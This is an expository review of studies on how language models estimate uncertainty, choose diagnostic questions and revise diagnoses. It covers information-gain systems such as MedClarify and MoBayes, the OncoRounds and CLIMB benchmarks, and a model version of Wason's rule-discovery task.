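Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested the idea on the records of 660 hospital patients. They gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, each patient's vital signs and laboratory results as text, and asked whether the patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no" predicted the diagnoses no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.50. The estimated chance of disease was always between 32.3% and 33.7%, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had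 heart failure. Asking the models to state a percentage was hardly better, with an AUROC of 0.51.

A classifier trained on the models' internal states did much better. For sepsis, it almost matched a classifier trained directly on the patients' data. This result resembles the triage study's and needs the same caution. The laboratory values were in the prompt, so the internal states would be expected to preserve them, and the classifier, unlike the models, was trained on labels showing which patients were ill. A list of numbers without symptoms or history is also an unusual way to describe a patient, and both models are now old.

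Longer diagnoses bring another complication. In September 2026, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, scored diagnoses by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a diagnosis of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The exponent averages over the tokens so that long names aren't penalized for their length, but this can reverse the order of the candidates. For example, one diagnosis might be a single token with a probability of 20%, while another has three tokens with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 80%, because the rest of the name is easy to predict once it has begun. The three-token name has a total probability of 4%, but it ranks higher because its perplexity is 2.9, lower than the single token's 5.0.

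Hirosawa and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B to score lists of ten diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced in 2023 for 392 published cases. Correct diagnoses tended to have lower perplexity than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67. When a list contained the correct diagnosis, that diagnosis had the lowest perplexity only about a quarter of the time, compared with the one in ten expected by chance. This is far too rarely to treat the scores as the weights in a differential diagnosis. The scoring model may also have seen some of the case reports during training.

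### Whether one internal state can hold several lines of reasoning

Even if output probabilities are a poor guide, a model might pursue several possibilities at once in its internal states, which researchers call superposition. They have studied it mainly with methods that let a model pass a list of numbers to itself between steps instead of writing a word. The experiments described here use maths problems and logic puzzles, not diagnosis, and they do not show how an ordinary chatbot handles a patient's case.

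In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained existing models to compress written reasoning into a shorter series of blends of words. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on four sets of fairly easy maths problems was 55.8%, compared with 53.8% for written reasoning, and the compressed reasoning was about five and a half times shorter. To count the lines of reasoning in the blends, the researchers had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem and checked how much probability the blends gave to each solution's steps. They found support for about three to four solutions at once.

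That count depends heavily on how Deng and colleagues calculated it. They scored each solution by averaging the logarithm of its probability over the steps, then converted the scores into shares. Suppose there are six steps, and at every step one solution gets a probability of 0.6 and another gets 0.3. Averaging favors the first by only 2 to 1, and their formula would count about 1.9 solutions. Multiplying the probabilities over the steps, which gives the probability of a whole sequence, favors the first by 64 to 1, and the same formula would count about 1.1.

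Alternative solutions to a maths problem also use many of the same numbers. In a problem about selling the eggs left over from 16, one solution might subtract three and then four, and another might subtract seven, but both contain 16, 9 and 18. Deng and colleagues allow for some overlap by treating only counts above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning. They didn't test whether removing one solution from the blends would affect the answer.

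Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran a test of that kind on a different method, Coconut, which feeds a model's last internal state back in as its next input. They first fine-tuned existing small models to use Coconut on puzzles that require following a chain of statements to a conclusion. Removing all of these latent steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already dominant at the first latent step, which suggests that the models found it while reading the question and then kept it through the later steps.

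By contrast, the small models trained from scratch, which did need their latent steps, gave most weight to the correct next step but kept some on other possible steps. Width, meaning how many numbers each internal state contains, mattered more than the number of layers. At the same total size, a wide model with two layers averaged 96% accuracy and a narrow one with 12 layers averaged 72%.

To check whether next-word training makes models commit, the researchers fed equal blends of several random words into Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model. The model's predictions narrowed sharply in the last layers, and this narrowing developed gradually during training. A copy with random weights didn't show the narrowing.

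The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both give reasons to doubt that blending words in an existing model without further training produces superposition. They disagree on whether further training can produce it, and they tested different training methods. The obvious next experiment would be to remove the latent steps, or the part that supports one solution, from Deng and colleagues' models.

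Both teams also look for alternatives mostly by translating internal states into words. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much information the internal states contained about a whole path through a network of points. They trained small models on puzzles with two correct paths and one wrong one. When a model produced one correct path, its earlier internal states contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the wrong one. On longer puzzles, which the same kind of model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45.

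This is the closest of these results to a differential diagnosis, because the models retained information about a good answer that they didn't give. But it shows only that the information is present, not whether the models use it. Suppressing the preeclampsia features in the pregnancy case changed the question the model asked, but nobody has shown that deleting the unused path in these puzzles would change anything.

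## How to measure whether a question separates the candidates

A model that weighs several diagnoses should ask questions whose answers could change how they rank. Questions are also easier to study than internal states because anyone can read them. The standard score for a question is its expected information gain, which is how much its answer would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, on average. Several diagnostic systems now choose questions by this score or aim for something similar, and comparing them with unaided models gives some idea of how good the models' own questions are.

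### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a set of probabilities contains:

entropy = p₁ × log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ × log₂(1/p₂) + …

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely, which for three diagnoses gives 1.58 bits. The invented patient has A with a probability of 60%, B with 30% and C with 10%, so the entropy is

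0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits

A question's expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, counting each answer according to how likely it is:

gain = entropy now − [P(present) × entropy if present + P(absent) × entropy if absent]

| | Finding 1 | Finding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the finding is present | 85% | 48% |
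| Entropy if present | 1.23 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Entropy if absent | 1.52 bits | 1.41 bits |
| Average entropy after the answer | 1.27 bits | 1.05 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.02 bits | 0.24 bits |

On average, asking about finding 2 reduces uncertainty about ten times as much as asking about finding 1. For both findings, a negative answer leaves more uncertainty than there was at the start, which can happen with a useful question because uncertainty only has to fall on average across the possible answers. If finding 2 is absent, for example, B becomes more likely than A, and a doctor who had been fairly confident of A should become less sure.

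### Confirming a diagnosis and separating it from others

Finding 1 fits the leading diagnosis well, but asking about it gives the doctor little information about which disease the patient has, because the answer will probably be "yes" in any case. If a finding were equally common in all three diseases, asking about it would give no such information.

A question aimed at the leading diagnosis can still separate the candidates. Finding 2 is also a sign of A, and its presence supports A much more strongly than finding 1 does. A doctor who knew how common each finding was in the other diseases would therefore ask about finding 2 whether they wanted only to confirm A or to compare all three diseases. In the preeclampsia case, a doctor could likewise ask about vision for either reason.

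Changing the candidates would make a better test. Suppose a third finding occurs in 90% of patients with C and 10% of those with A or B. Asking about finding 3 gains 0.21 bits, slightly less than finding 2. Now suppose B occurs only in pregnancy and the patient is a man. That leaves A at 86% and C at 14%, so finding 2 gains only 0.06 bits and finding 3 gains 0.28. If the case is changed from a woman to a man, a model that had been weighing B should switch its question from finding 2 to finding 3, while a model that just looks for typical signs of A has no reason to switch.

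### One turn of MedClarify

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, built a system that makes a language model compare possible questions before it asks one. One of their simulated patients is a 50-year-old man who has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. He has pancreatitis, which the system doesn't know. Each turn has four steps:

1. The model lists five candidate diagnoses and gives each a confidence score between 0.1 and 1.
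2. It writes five possible questions. Four of them each try to count against the leading diagnosis and support one of the others. The fifth looks for diseases that aren't on the list.
3. For each question, the model writes the list of diagnoses it would give if the patient said yes, and the list it would give if he said no. The system scores the questions using these lists and asks the one with the highest score.
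4. The system updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, adds the patient's answer to the case and starts again.

The system stops after ten questions, or earlier if the leading diagnosis passes 97% or leads the next by more than 85 percentage points. For this patient, it first asked whether the pain got worse with a deep breath. Later questions covered vomiting and alcohol, and its final diagnosis was pancreatitis. When the same model chose questions without the scoring, it asked mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and its final diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome.

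Half of the score in step 3 comes from the fall in entropy. Another 35% depends on how different the diseases on the "yes" list are from those on the "no" list. The last 15% rewards lists that stay spread over several diagnoses, so that the system doesn't drop rare ones too early.

The entropy part of the score differs from expected information gain because it weights "yes" and "no" equally, however likely each is. This can greatly overrate a question about a rare sign. Suppose a sign occurs only in C, and only in one in ten patients with C. Finding it would settle the diagnosis, but only 1% of patients like the invented one have it, so the true expected gain is about 0.03 bits. Equal weighting gives 0.66, compared with 0.26 for finding 2. The other parts of the score may sometimes compensate, but they aren't guaranteed to.

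### Four other systems

Cooper and colleagues introduced CuriosiTree, a method for choosing whether to ask the patient a question, order a laboratory test, search Wikipedia or write out some reasoning. It simulates the result of each action and counts how many of the current candidates that result would rule out. This count is a crude substitute for information gain. Neither finding 1 nor finding 2 strictly rules out A, B or C, so a strict count would score both questions zero.

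BED-LLM (Choudhury et al., 2026) selects questions by expected information gain and commits to a hypothesis when it is the only one left. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) adapts this method to DDXPlus, a large set of artificial patient records covering 49 diseases.

*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes LA-CDM, which divides diagnosis between two agents that share one language model. The hypothesis agent names the most likely diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent then orders a test or makes the diagnosis. LA-CDM doesn't calculate information gain. Instead, the decision agent learns by trial and error from a reward for being right and a penalty for expensive tests. The researchers used the records of real patients with one of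 four abdominal diseases.

MoBayes, the system in which a separate program tracks the probabilities, does calculate the gain with the formula above. If a patient gives a vague answer about a finding, such as "I think so", the program gives it half weight by averaging the finding's frequency in each disease with 100%. For finding 2, the frequencies of 70%, 10% and 30% become 85%, 55% and 65%, and the probability of A rises to 69% instead of 87.5%.

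Because the program treats findings as independent, it asks some odd questions. In a sample consultation from Kesmen and colleagues, a patient with chest pain reported being a current smoker. Four questions later, the system asked whether the patient was a former smoker.

### How much the systems gained

The results below come from different sets of patients, so the accuracy of one system can't be compared with that of another.

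| System | Language model | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedClarify | Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 44% | 38% when the model chose its own questions |
| BED-LLM, as adapted by Zhou and colleagues | Three small open models (2024–2025) | 87% | About 33% with no questions |
| LA-CDM | Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 81.3% | 74.9% with ReAct, a simpler prompting method, and no training |
| MoBayes | GPT-5.4-nano (2026) | 78% | 60% for the larger GPT-5.4 on its own |

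The gain of 26.9 percentage points that Wong and colleagues emphasize is relative to a model that saw only the patient's age, sex and main symptom and couldn't ask anything. About 21 of those points came from being able to ask questions. The remaining 5.7 are the gain over a model that chose its own questions, and some of that may be due to the Bayesian updating. With GPT-5.1, a stronger model from 2025, the gain on one of the three sets of cases was only 2.3 points.

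Cooper and colleagues tested CuriosiTree on simulated patients, using Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. When the patient had lupus, CuriosiTree made more correct diagnoses at lower cost than the model did when it rated the possible actions itself.

The LA-CDM results suggest that a two-agent structure is not enough without training. Before training, the system scored 64.5%, about ten points below ReAct. Training raised its accuracy. In a trained version without the penalty for expensive tests, removing the hypothesis agent lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5%. However, that agent outputs only one diagnosis, so the system has no written list of competing diagnoses to separate.

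In Zhou and colleagues' tests, BED-LLM's accuracy was 87.35% with all three language models, so the models probably contributed little to the result. They probably also contributed little to the results of Zhou and colleagues' own system, CaRDI, which uses 100,000 patient records to estimate how common each finding is and gives the language model's initial assessment a weight of 2%.

MoBayes had a similar advantage in the comparison in the table, since its statistics came from about a million records in the dataset that also supplied the test patients. Kesmen and colleagues' other comparison removes this advantage by having MoBayes use a language model's own probabilities. With probabilities from GPT-5.4, MoBayes diagnosed 70% of 50 simulated patients correctly, while GPT-5.4 on its own diagnosed 72%. With probabilities from Gemini 3.1, MoBayes got 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own got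 70%. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that MoBayes still did better. MoBayes also had an easier task than it would in a clinic, because the researchers generated each patient's symptoms independently of one another, as MoBayes assumes.

The large models did worse than MoBayes on rare diseases, which may mean they use some of their knowledge poorly. But the comparison no longer gives much support to the explicit-structure view. In another test, on 100 cases based on medical exam questions, MoBayes got 70 right using probabilities from GPT-5.4-nano, while GPT-5.4-nano alone got 71 right with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

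### When the model supplies its own probabilities

Information gain is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If a model wrongly puts A at 97%, B at 2% and C at 1%, the entropy is just 0.22 bits, so no question can appear to have an expected gain above that. A system using these numbers would have little reason to ask more questions.

Stated confidence is often wrong by a wide margin. In Wong and colleagues' tests, the confidence of the model that chose its own questions differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. MedClarify reduced the gap to 16 points, which is still large. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained their hypothesis agent to report its confidence accurately, with a reward based on log(c) when it was right and log(1 − c) when it was wrong, where c is the stated confidence as a fraction. An agent that is right 60% of the time gets the highest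 average reward by reporting 0.6. The average gap fell from about 7 points to 4, though with only four possible diseases.

Entropy can also fall without new information about the patient. Cooper and colleagues examined 95 times when CuriosiTree chose to write out its reasoning. The leading diagnosis stayed the same in 84% of them, and entropy fell in 62%. In one consultation about lupus, the system asked two questions and then wrote three very similar notes about the patient's reaction to sunlight. Cooper and colleagues say these steps helped raise its confidence enough to make the diagnosis. The diagnosis was correct, but repeating the same evidence shouldn't have made the system more confident.

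MedClarify provides the best evidence that unaided models choose their questions imperfectly, because it compares the same model with and without help. It doesn't show whether the unaided model weighs candidates internally, because a model can weigh them and still ask a poor question. MedClarify makes the model write down five candidates before every question, so its success can't show what the model would have considered without that instruction.

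### When some mistakes are worse than others

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so 60%, 30% and 10% give 1.30 bits whether C is a cold or a heart attack. If C is a heart attack, finding 3 is much more useful to a doctor who mustn't miss it, even though finding 2 has a slightly higher expected gain. Asking about finding 3 moves the probability of C to either 50% or about 1%, while asking about finding 2 leaves it at either 6% or 13%.

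Zhou and colleagues make this objection with the example of a patient who may have acid reflux. A question that makes reflux more likely can reduce uncertainty without settling whether acute coronary syndrome should stay on the list. They designed CaRDI to reduce the expected harm from a wrong or incomplete answer instead:

loss = ½ × (1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0) + ½ × (weighted share of the reference differential diagnosis left out)

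Severe diseases count double in the second part. Suppose the reference list contains three equally likely diseases, one of them severe, and the system names the right leading diagnosis. Leaving out the severe disease gives a loss of 0.25, and leaving out a mild one gives 0.125.

The researchers compared two versions after a single answer, one that chose its first question by risk and one that chose it by entropy. Across 980 artificial patients, the leading diagnosis was correct about 3 percentage points more often when the question was chosen by risk, although the average remaining entropy was almost the same.

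In one example, a patient with a cough had viral pharyngitis, a throat infection. The entropy-based version asked about pain. The answer reduced entropy from 0.718 to 0.624 (the maximum is 1), but a general upper respiratory infection then ranked first. The risk-based version asked about sweating. Entropy rose slightly, to 0.723, but the correct diagnosis ranked first. This shows that the question that reduces uncertainty the most doesn't always lead to the right answer. The example is little help in judging dangerous errors, since both diagnoses are usually minor, and the result for a single patient could be luck.

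The results for whole consultations are more relevant to severe disease. Replacing risk with entropy in CaRDI hardly changed accuracy, which was about 96% for both. But with entropy, the final list left out at least one severe alternative for 39% of patients, compared with 30% with risk. CaRDI's lists are long, averaging 15 of 49 possible diagnoses. Counting a severe disease double is a modest allowance if the disease could be fatal.

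A model may ask a question with low information gain to check for something unlikely but dangerous, so a low gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to compare the candidates. The question about chest pain in the heart failure case could have been asked for this reason. Researchers would need to score a model's questions by both uncertainty and risk before concluding that it had ignored the alternatives.

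### Cost and urgency

Clinicians also consider what a question or test costs. CuriosiTree subtracts a cost from each action's estimated gain:

value = estimated information gain − 0.1 × cost

The penalty is 1 for reasoning or searching Wikipedia, 2 for asking the patient a question and 3 for a laboratory test. A test therefore has to be worth 0.1 more than a question for the system to choose it. Cooper and colleagues say the exact penalties are largely arbitrary. In CaRDI, each question carries a penalty of 0.02 on the same scale as the loss, so the system should keep asking only while the expected reduction in risk from further questions is greater than their penalty.

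LA-CDM measures the price of tests in dollars, and Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO also accounts for their price. Adding a penalty for expensive tests to LA-CDM's training reduced the average bill per patient from $1,428 to $1,296, while accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.3%. LA-CDM could save money only by skipping tests that the patient's own doctors had ordered, because no other test results were available.

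None of these systems accounts for how quickly a patient might get worse. Two tests can have the same expected information gain and the same price, but if one takes ten minutes and the other two days, only the first is much use for a patient who may be having a heart attack. Sometimes the right decision is to start treatment before asking anything else, even though the entropy over diagnoses is still high.

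## What models ask for when they must gather the evidence

A model that has to gather its own evidence can miss a diagnosis because it stops asking too soon, asks about the wrong things or misreads the answers. Two tests from 2026 let models choose their own questions, and their results differ on which of these problems matters most.

### Blood cancer cases in three rounds

Braitsch and colleagues mainly fault models for requesting too little evidence. Their test, OncoRounds, came out in July 2026 and covers 32 models released between December 2024 and February 2026. Its 20 invented patients have blood cancers or related bone marrow disorders, and each case has three rounds. In the first round, the model can request items such as blood counts and bedside scans. Biopsies become available in the second, and genetic tests and the patient's detailed treatment history in the third. On each turn,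 the model either requests one item or gives a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 model, matched the requests to the available items and graded the answers.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Diagnosis correct | 49% | 45% | 42% |
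| Diagnosis partly correct | 34% | 49% | 47% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17% | 7% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 68%, and the average was 56%. All 32 models did worst at listing alternative diagnoses, averaging 44%, compared with 67% for the main diagnosis. This weakness is relevant to whether models weigh several candidates, but Braitsch and colleagues warn that the alternatives were the most subjective part to grade.

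Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. The researchers conclude that the models' main weakness is failing to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. A correlation across models can't establish that, because a stronger model may both ask for more and know more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B made almost the same number of requests per round (4.3 and 4.1) but scored 65% and 40%.

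The prompt may also explain some of the drop in requests in the last round, because it told the models that this was the final round and that they should provide a definitive diagnosis and treatment plan. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model, wrote that the chromosome results were critical and that it should request them, then decided that the prompt meant it should answer immediately. GLM 4.7, also from 2025, dropped a request for another patient's treatment history for the same reason. About four in ten requests also produced no information, for example because they were invalid or came too early, and the test cut off models that made too many wrong requests.

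### Whether wrong diagnoses persisted

In 323 instances, a model's first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct, and 212 of these (66%) were still wrong or partly correct in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring. They write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but in their data 151 of the 307 correct first-round diagnoses (49%) stayed correct, so the rate for incorrect ones was only about a third higher.

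Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because the correct answer became more detailed each round. In one case, the first-round answer was myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukemia. By the third round, it was acute myeloid leukemia, together with the official subtype, the type of chromosome damage and the risk category. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly changed its diagnosis from the first disease to the second, but got only partial credit because it used another name for the subtype and left out the risk category. The researchers counted this as a deterioration. Of the 29 models that started out correct on this case, 26 deteriorated. Three cases account for 70 of the study's 156 deteriorations, and the researchers found that most of the models involved had the right broad disease but not the full subtype.

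A model that correctly diagnoses leukemia but never requests the chromosome results needed to name the subtype is failing to gather evidence, which is a different problem from anchoring. The share of completely wrong diagnoses also fell from 17% in the first round to 12% in the third, which would be unlikely if models generally failed to revise their diagnoses.

The models apparently also saw the grades for their earlier answers, since the grades come up in several models' written reasoning. Qwen3 Next 80B, a 2025 model, kept a mistaken diagnosis of a lymphoma linked to transplants after the grader had marked it partly correct. Doctors don't get this kind of feedback, and here it gave the model a reason to keep the diagnosis.

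Some models revised well. By the third round, Claude Opus 4.5 had corrected all six of its initial diagnoses that were wrong or partly correct, while Qwen3 Next corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, but the gap is too wide to conclude that all language models stick with their initial diagnoses.

### Labels for reasoning errors

The study's abstract names search satisficing, anchoring and premature closure as the main ways models failed. The evidence is a review in which Claude Opus 4.6 read 1,008 pieces of written reasoning from 17 models and marked an error in only 89 (8.8%). The review left out incomplete work-ups, missed findings and incorrect diagnoses, so 8.8% is not the models' overall failure rate. But it does mean that the named biases account for few of the failures.

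The labels also look unreliable. In one case, a 70-year-old man had a dark lump on his ankle caused by a lymphoma that had come back. Three models wrongly favored Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with weakened immunity. The reviewer called this error anchoring in Claude Sonnet 4.6, premature closure in Claude Opus 4.6, and availability bias in Kimi K2 Thinking. Human reviewers have also had trouble agreeing on which bias is present in a case.

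Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed a man with septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any tests. A blood count would have shown that he had leukemia.

The abstract also says that the quality of the models' reasoning "decorrelated from accuracy", but the results show a positive correlation of 0.56 across the 17 models. Most of the reasoning scored well even though average accuracy was only 56%, which may be what the researchers meant.

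No clinicians took the test. One hematologist wrote the cases and seven others reviewed them. When Braitsch and colleagues say that the models fail in the same way as inexperienced doctors, they rely on earlier descriptions of such doctors, not on a comparison using the same patients.

### A model that kept asking

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, September 2026) describes a model that used nearly all its questions and still did badly. The test uses artificial patients who have between one and four diseases, and the model has to name all of them. The task differs from differential diagnosis, where the candidates are usually alternatives and most are wrong, but it tests a related skill, because a model that stops considering other diseases after finding one will miss the rest. The researchers tested six 2026 models, with written reasoning switched off or set as low as possible.

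When the models had to question a simulated patient, none named exactly the right set of diseases in more than 10% of cases. One of the two sets of cases came from DDXPlus, the artificial records used to test several of the question-choosing systems. On these cases, GPT-5.6 got 8% right by asking questions and only 11% when it received the whole record. A simple statistical classifier trained on similar cases got between 79% and 99% right, depending on the number of diseases, so the records contained enough information to do much better.

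To find out at what stage a model misses a second disease, Kesmen and colleagues built 168 matched pairs of patients from seven common illnesses, such as influenza, bronchitis and ear infections. One patient in each pair had a single disease, and the other had the same disease plus a second one. Both consultations opened with the same complaint. GPT-5.6 could ask up to 20 questions from a menu of 49, and a program took the answers directly from the patient's record. The model could stop at any time, but it used all 20 questions in 334 of the 336 consultations and 19 in the other two.

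The researchers compared its questions with those of a decision tree, a branching list of questions that a program learns from examples, in this case 10,752 training records. The program first found the question whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the patients' diseases. It then split the records by answer and chose the next question separately for each group, continuing until further splits stopped being useful. A new patient's answers determine their path through the tree, which averaged 10 questions for patients with one disease and 7.5 for patients with two.

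To score both sets of questions on the same scale, the researchers used a separate probability model. It assigned a probability to each of the 28 possible answers (seven single diseases and 21 pairs) and updated these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every reply. The researchers measured the information gained as the resulting fall in entropy, in bits.

| | One disease | Two diseases |
|---|---|---|
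| Bits gained per question, tree | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Bits gained per question, GPT-5.6 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Final probability of the correct answer, tree | 97% | 76% |
| Final probability of the correct answer, GPT-5.6 | 86% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 learned less per question than the tree did, counting only as many questions as the tree asked. It was still behind the tree after all 20 questions.

GPT-5.6 also asked few of the tree's questions, no more than chance would predict. Over the same number of questions, it asked 21% of the tree's questions for patients with one disease and 12% for patients with two, compared with about 20% and 15% for picking at random from the menu. But the model wasn't choosing at random. It had a fairly consistent routine, and its first five questions were mostly the same for both patients in a pair.

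Questions that differ from the tree's could still be good ones, and the tree had an unfair advantage. It was trained on records produced by the same program as the test patients, so its training data reflected how often each finding occurred in these artificial cases. GPT-5.6 had only its general medical knowledge, and a question that would help in a real clinic may be less useful for a DDXPlus patient.

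### Choosing questions and interpreting answers

Kesmen and colleagues separated the two skills by swapping the evidence. They gave GPT-5.6 the answers to the tree's questions, and gave a fixed statistical classifier the answers GPT-5.6 had gathered. The table shows how often each combination identified exactly the right diseases.

| Source of the evidence | Diagnosis by | One disease | Two diseases |
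|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | GPT-5.6, during the consultation | 36% | 17% |
| The tree's questions | GPT-5.6 | 47% | 23% |
| The full record | GPT-5.6 | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6's questions | Classifier | 74% | 46% |
| The tree's questions | Classifier | 89% | 73% |
| The full record | Classifier | 86% | 79% |

Better questions make the classifier more accurate. For patients with two diseases, it was right 73% of the time using the tree's evidence and 46% using GPT-5.6's, even though GPT-5.6 had asked more than twice as many questions. With 20 randomly chosen answers about a separate group of patients with two diseases, it was right 50% of the time. The comparison is rough because the patients differed, but it gives no sign that GPT-5.6's choices were better than random ones for this purpose.

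The model had more trouble interpreting the answers. Even with the full record, its accuracy on patients with two diseases rose only from 17% to 26%. This result is hard to reconcile with OncoRounds's conclusion that seeking information is the main difficulty, though the cases are very different. The classifier had again been trained on thousands of labeled records, so part of its lead reflects familiarity with artificial patients. Some of GPT-5.6's errors came from naming too many diseases. It named two or more in 42% of consultations with patients who had only one, perhaps because the prompt included a warning that there might be several and an instruction to look for them.

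### Missing the second disease

Kesmen and colleagues describe the models as "single-hypothesis trackers" that pursue whichever disease the opening complaint suggests. Their best evidence comes from 195 patients, each with two equally severe diseases. They tested GPT-5.6 on each patient twice, with the opening complaint describing a different one of the two diseases each time. It named the disease described in the opening complaint 65% of the time and the other disease 32% of the time. It named both in only 17% of consultations. Gemma-4, a smaller open model, showed the same pattern less strongly, at 58% and 41%.

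Another experiment changed only two symptoms in the opening. GPT-5.6 was more likely to name the second disease when these symptoms pointed to it too. It did so 51% of the time when the two diseases shared both symptoms, and 37% of the time when both symptoms belonged only to the first disease.

This fits the early-commitment view, but the evidence doesn't fully support the label. A model that tracked only one hypothesis probably wouldn't name two or more diseases so often in patients who had just one. The researchers also say their formal account of a single-hypothesis tracker does not describe how a language model computes its answer. GPT-5.6 might have considered several explanations for the opening complaint without looking for a separate illness.

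Weighing diagnoses against each other could even cause this failure. Counting evidence for one disease against the others is right when a patient has only one disease, but wrong when the patient has two, such as bronchitis and an ear infection. Kesmen and colleagues make a similar argument, and they found a hint of the problem. With the full record, adding a second disease made GPT-5.6 miss the first in 8.3% more cases, compared with 3.6% for the classifier, though that difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer with the tree's evidence, at 11.3% for GPT-5.6 and 2.4% for the classifier.

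### When models stop asking

GPT-5.6 asked nearly every question it could when choosing from the menu, but stopped after a median of seven when it questioned a simulated patient in its own words. The limit was 20 in both tests. The tests also differed in their patients and the number of possible diseases, among other things, so it isn't clear which differences mattered. A visible list of unused questions may have led the model to keep asking.

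Small changes to the format can also have a big effect on when a model stops asking questions. In one version of the free-text test, the running count of questions appeared in the model's general instructions, and four open models stopped after a median of 8 to 14 questions. In a later version, the count appeared after each of the patient's answers, and they stopped after 17 to 20. GPT-5.6 stopped after seven in both versions. A single test therefore can't establish how early a model stops in general.

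Making the models ask more questions didn't improve their diagnoses. When Kesmen and colleagues forced GPT-5.6 to continue to 20 questions, most of the diseases it added to its answer were wrong. Among patients with one disease, the four open models identified exactly the right disease 25% of the time after three questions but only 15% after 20. OncoRounds found that models that obtain more information do better, but it didn't test whether the same model improves when it has to keep asking.

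### Looking for confirmation

If a model's questions follow its first idea, it may be collecting only evidence that supports that idea. Peter Wason's rule-discovery task tests for this directly. In 1960, Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but people often assume something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. They then try 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24, get a "yes" each time and become more confident in the wrong rule.

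Only six of the 29 got the rule right on their first announcement, though 21 eventually found it. The six had run 1.79 tests that went against their current guess for every test that agreed with it. The ratio was 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of the task to eight models from 2024 and 2025. They ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning, making eleven setups. Each setup played 80 games with various hidden rules and up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every setup proposed more tests that agreed with its guess than tests that went against it, with between 0.14 and 0.72 opposing tests for each agreeing one.

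Setups with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, and the same was true of people. But with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games, up from 33% without it, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models also improved while their ratios fell. So success must depend on more than the ratio, which wasn't a reliable sign of improvement for these models.

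The researchers also tried two instructions psychologists had developed for people. The first was to take a property of the last test and propose something opposite. The second was to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and the rule for everything that doesn't fit it. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%, but these figures match only the six setups with written reasoning. In the five setups without it, the first instruction raised average success from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

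### Why a confirming test can be a good one

A test that fits the current guess isn't always biased. Suppose three rules are equally likely after the sequence 2, 4, 6: the numbers go up by two, they are even and increasing, or they are just increasing. The current guess is that they go up by two.

| Next test | Agrees with the guess? | Rules it fits | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
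| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | All three | 0 bits |
| 1, 3, 5 | Yes | Up by two; increasing | 0.92 bits |
| 1, 2, 7 | No | Increasing | 0.92 bits |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | None | 0 bits |

The second test agrees with the guess but is just as informative as the third, which goes against it. A "no" to 1, 3, 5 would also prove the guess wrong. The last test goes against the guess but is useless, because all three rules predict the same answer. Counting how many tests agree with a model's guess therefore doesn't measure how well the model chooses tests.

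A confirming test can refute a guess when the true rule excludes some cases that the guess allows. In Wason's original task, the true rule was broader than the usual guess. Everything that fitted the guess also fitted the rule, so confirming tests could never expose the mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their measure on the grounds that their hidden rules are also generally broad.

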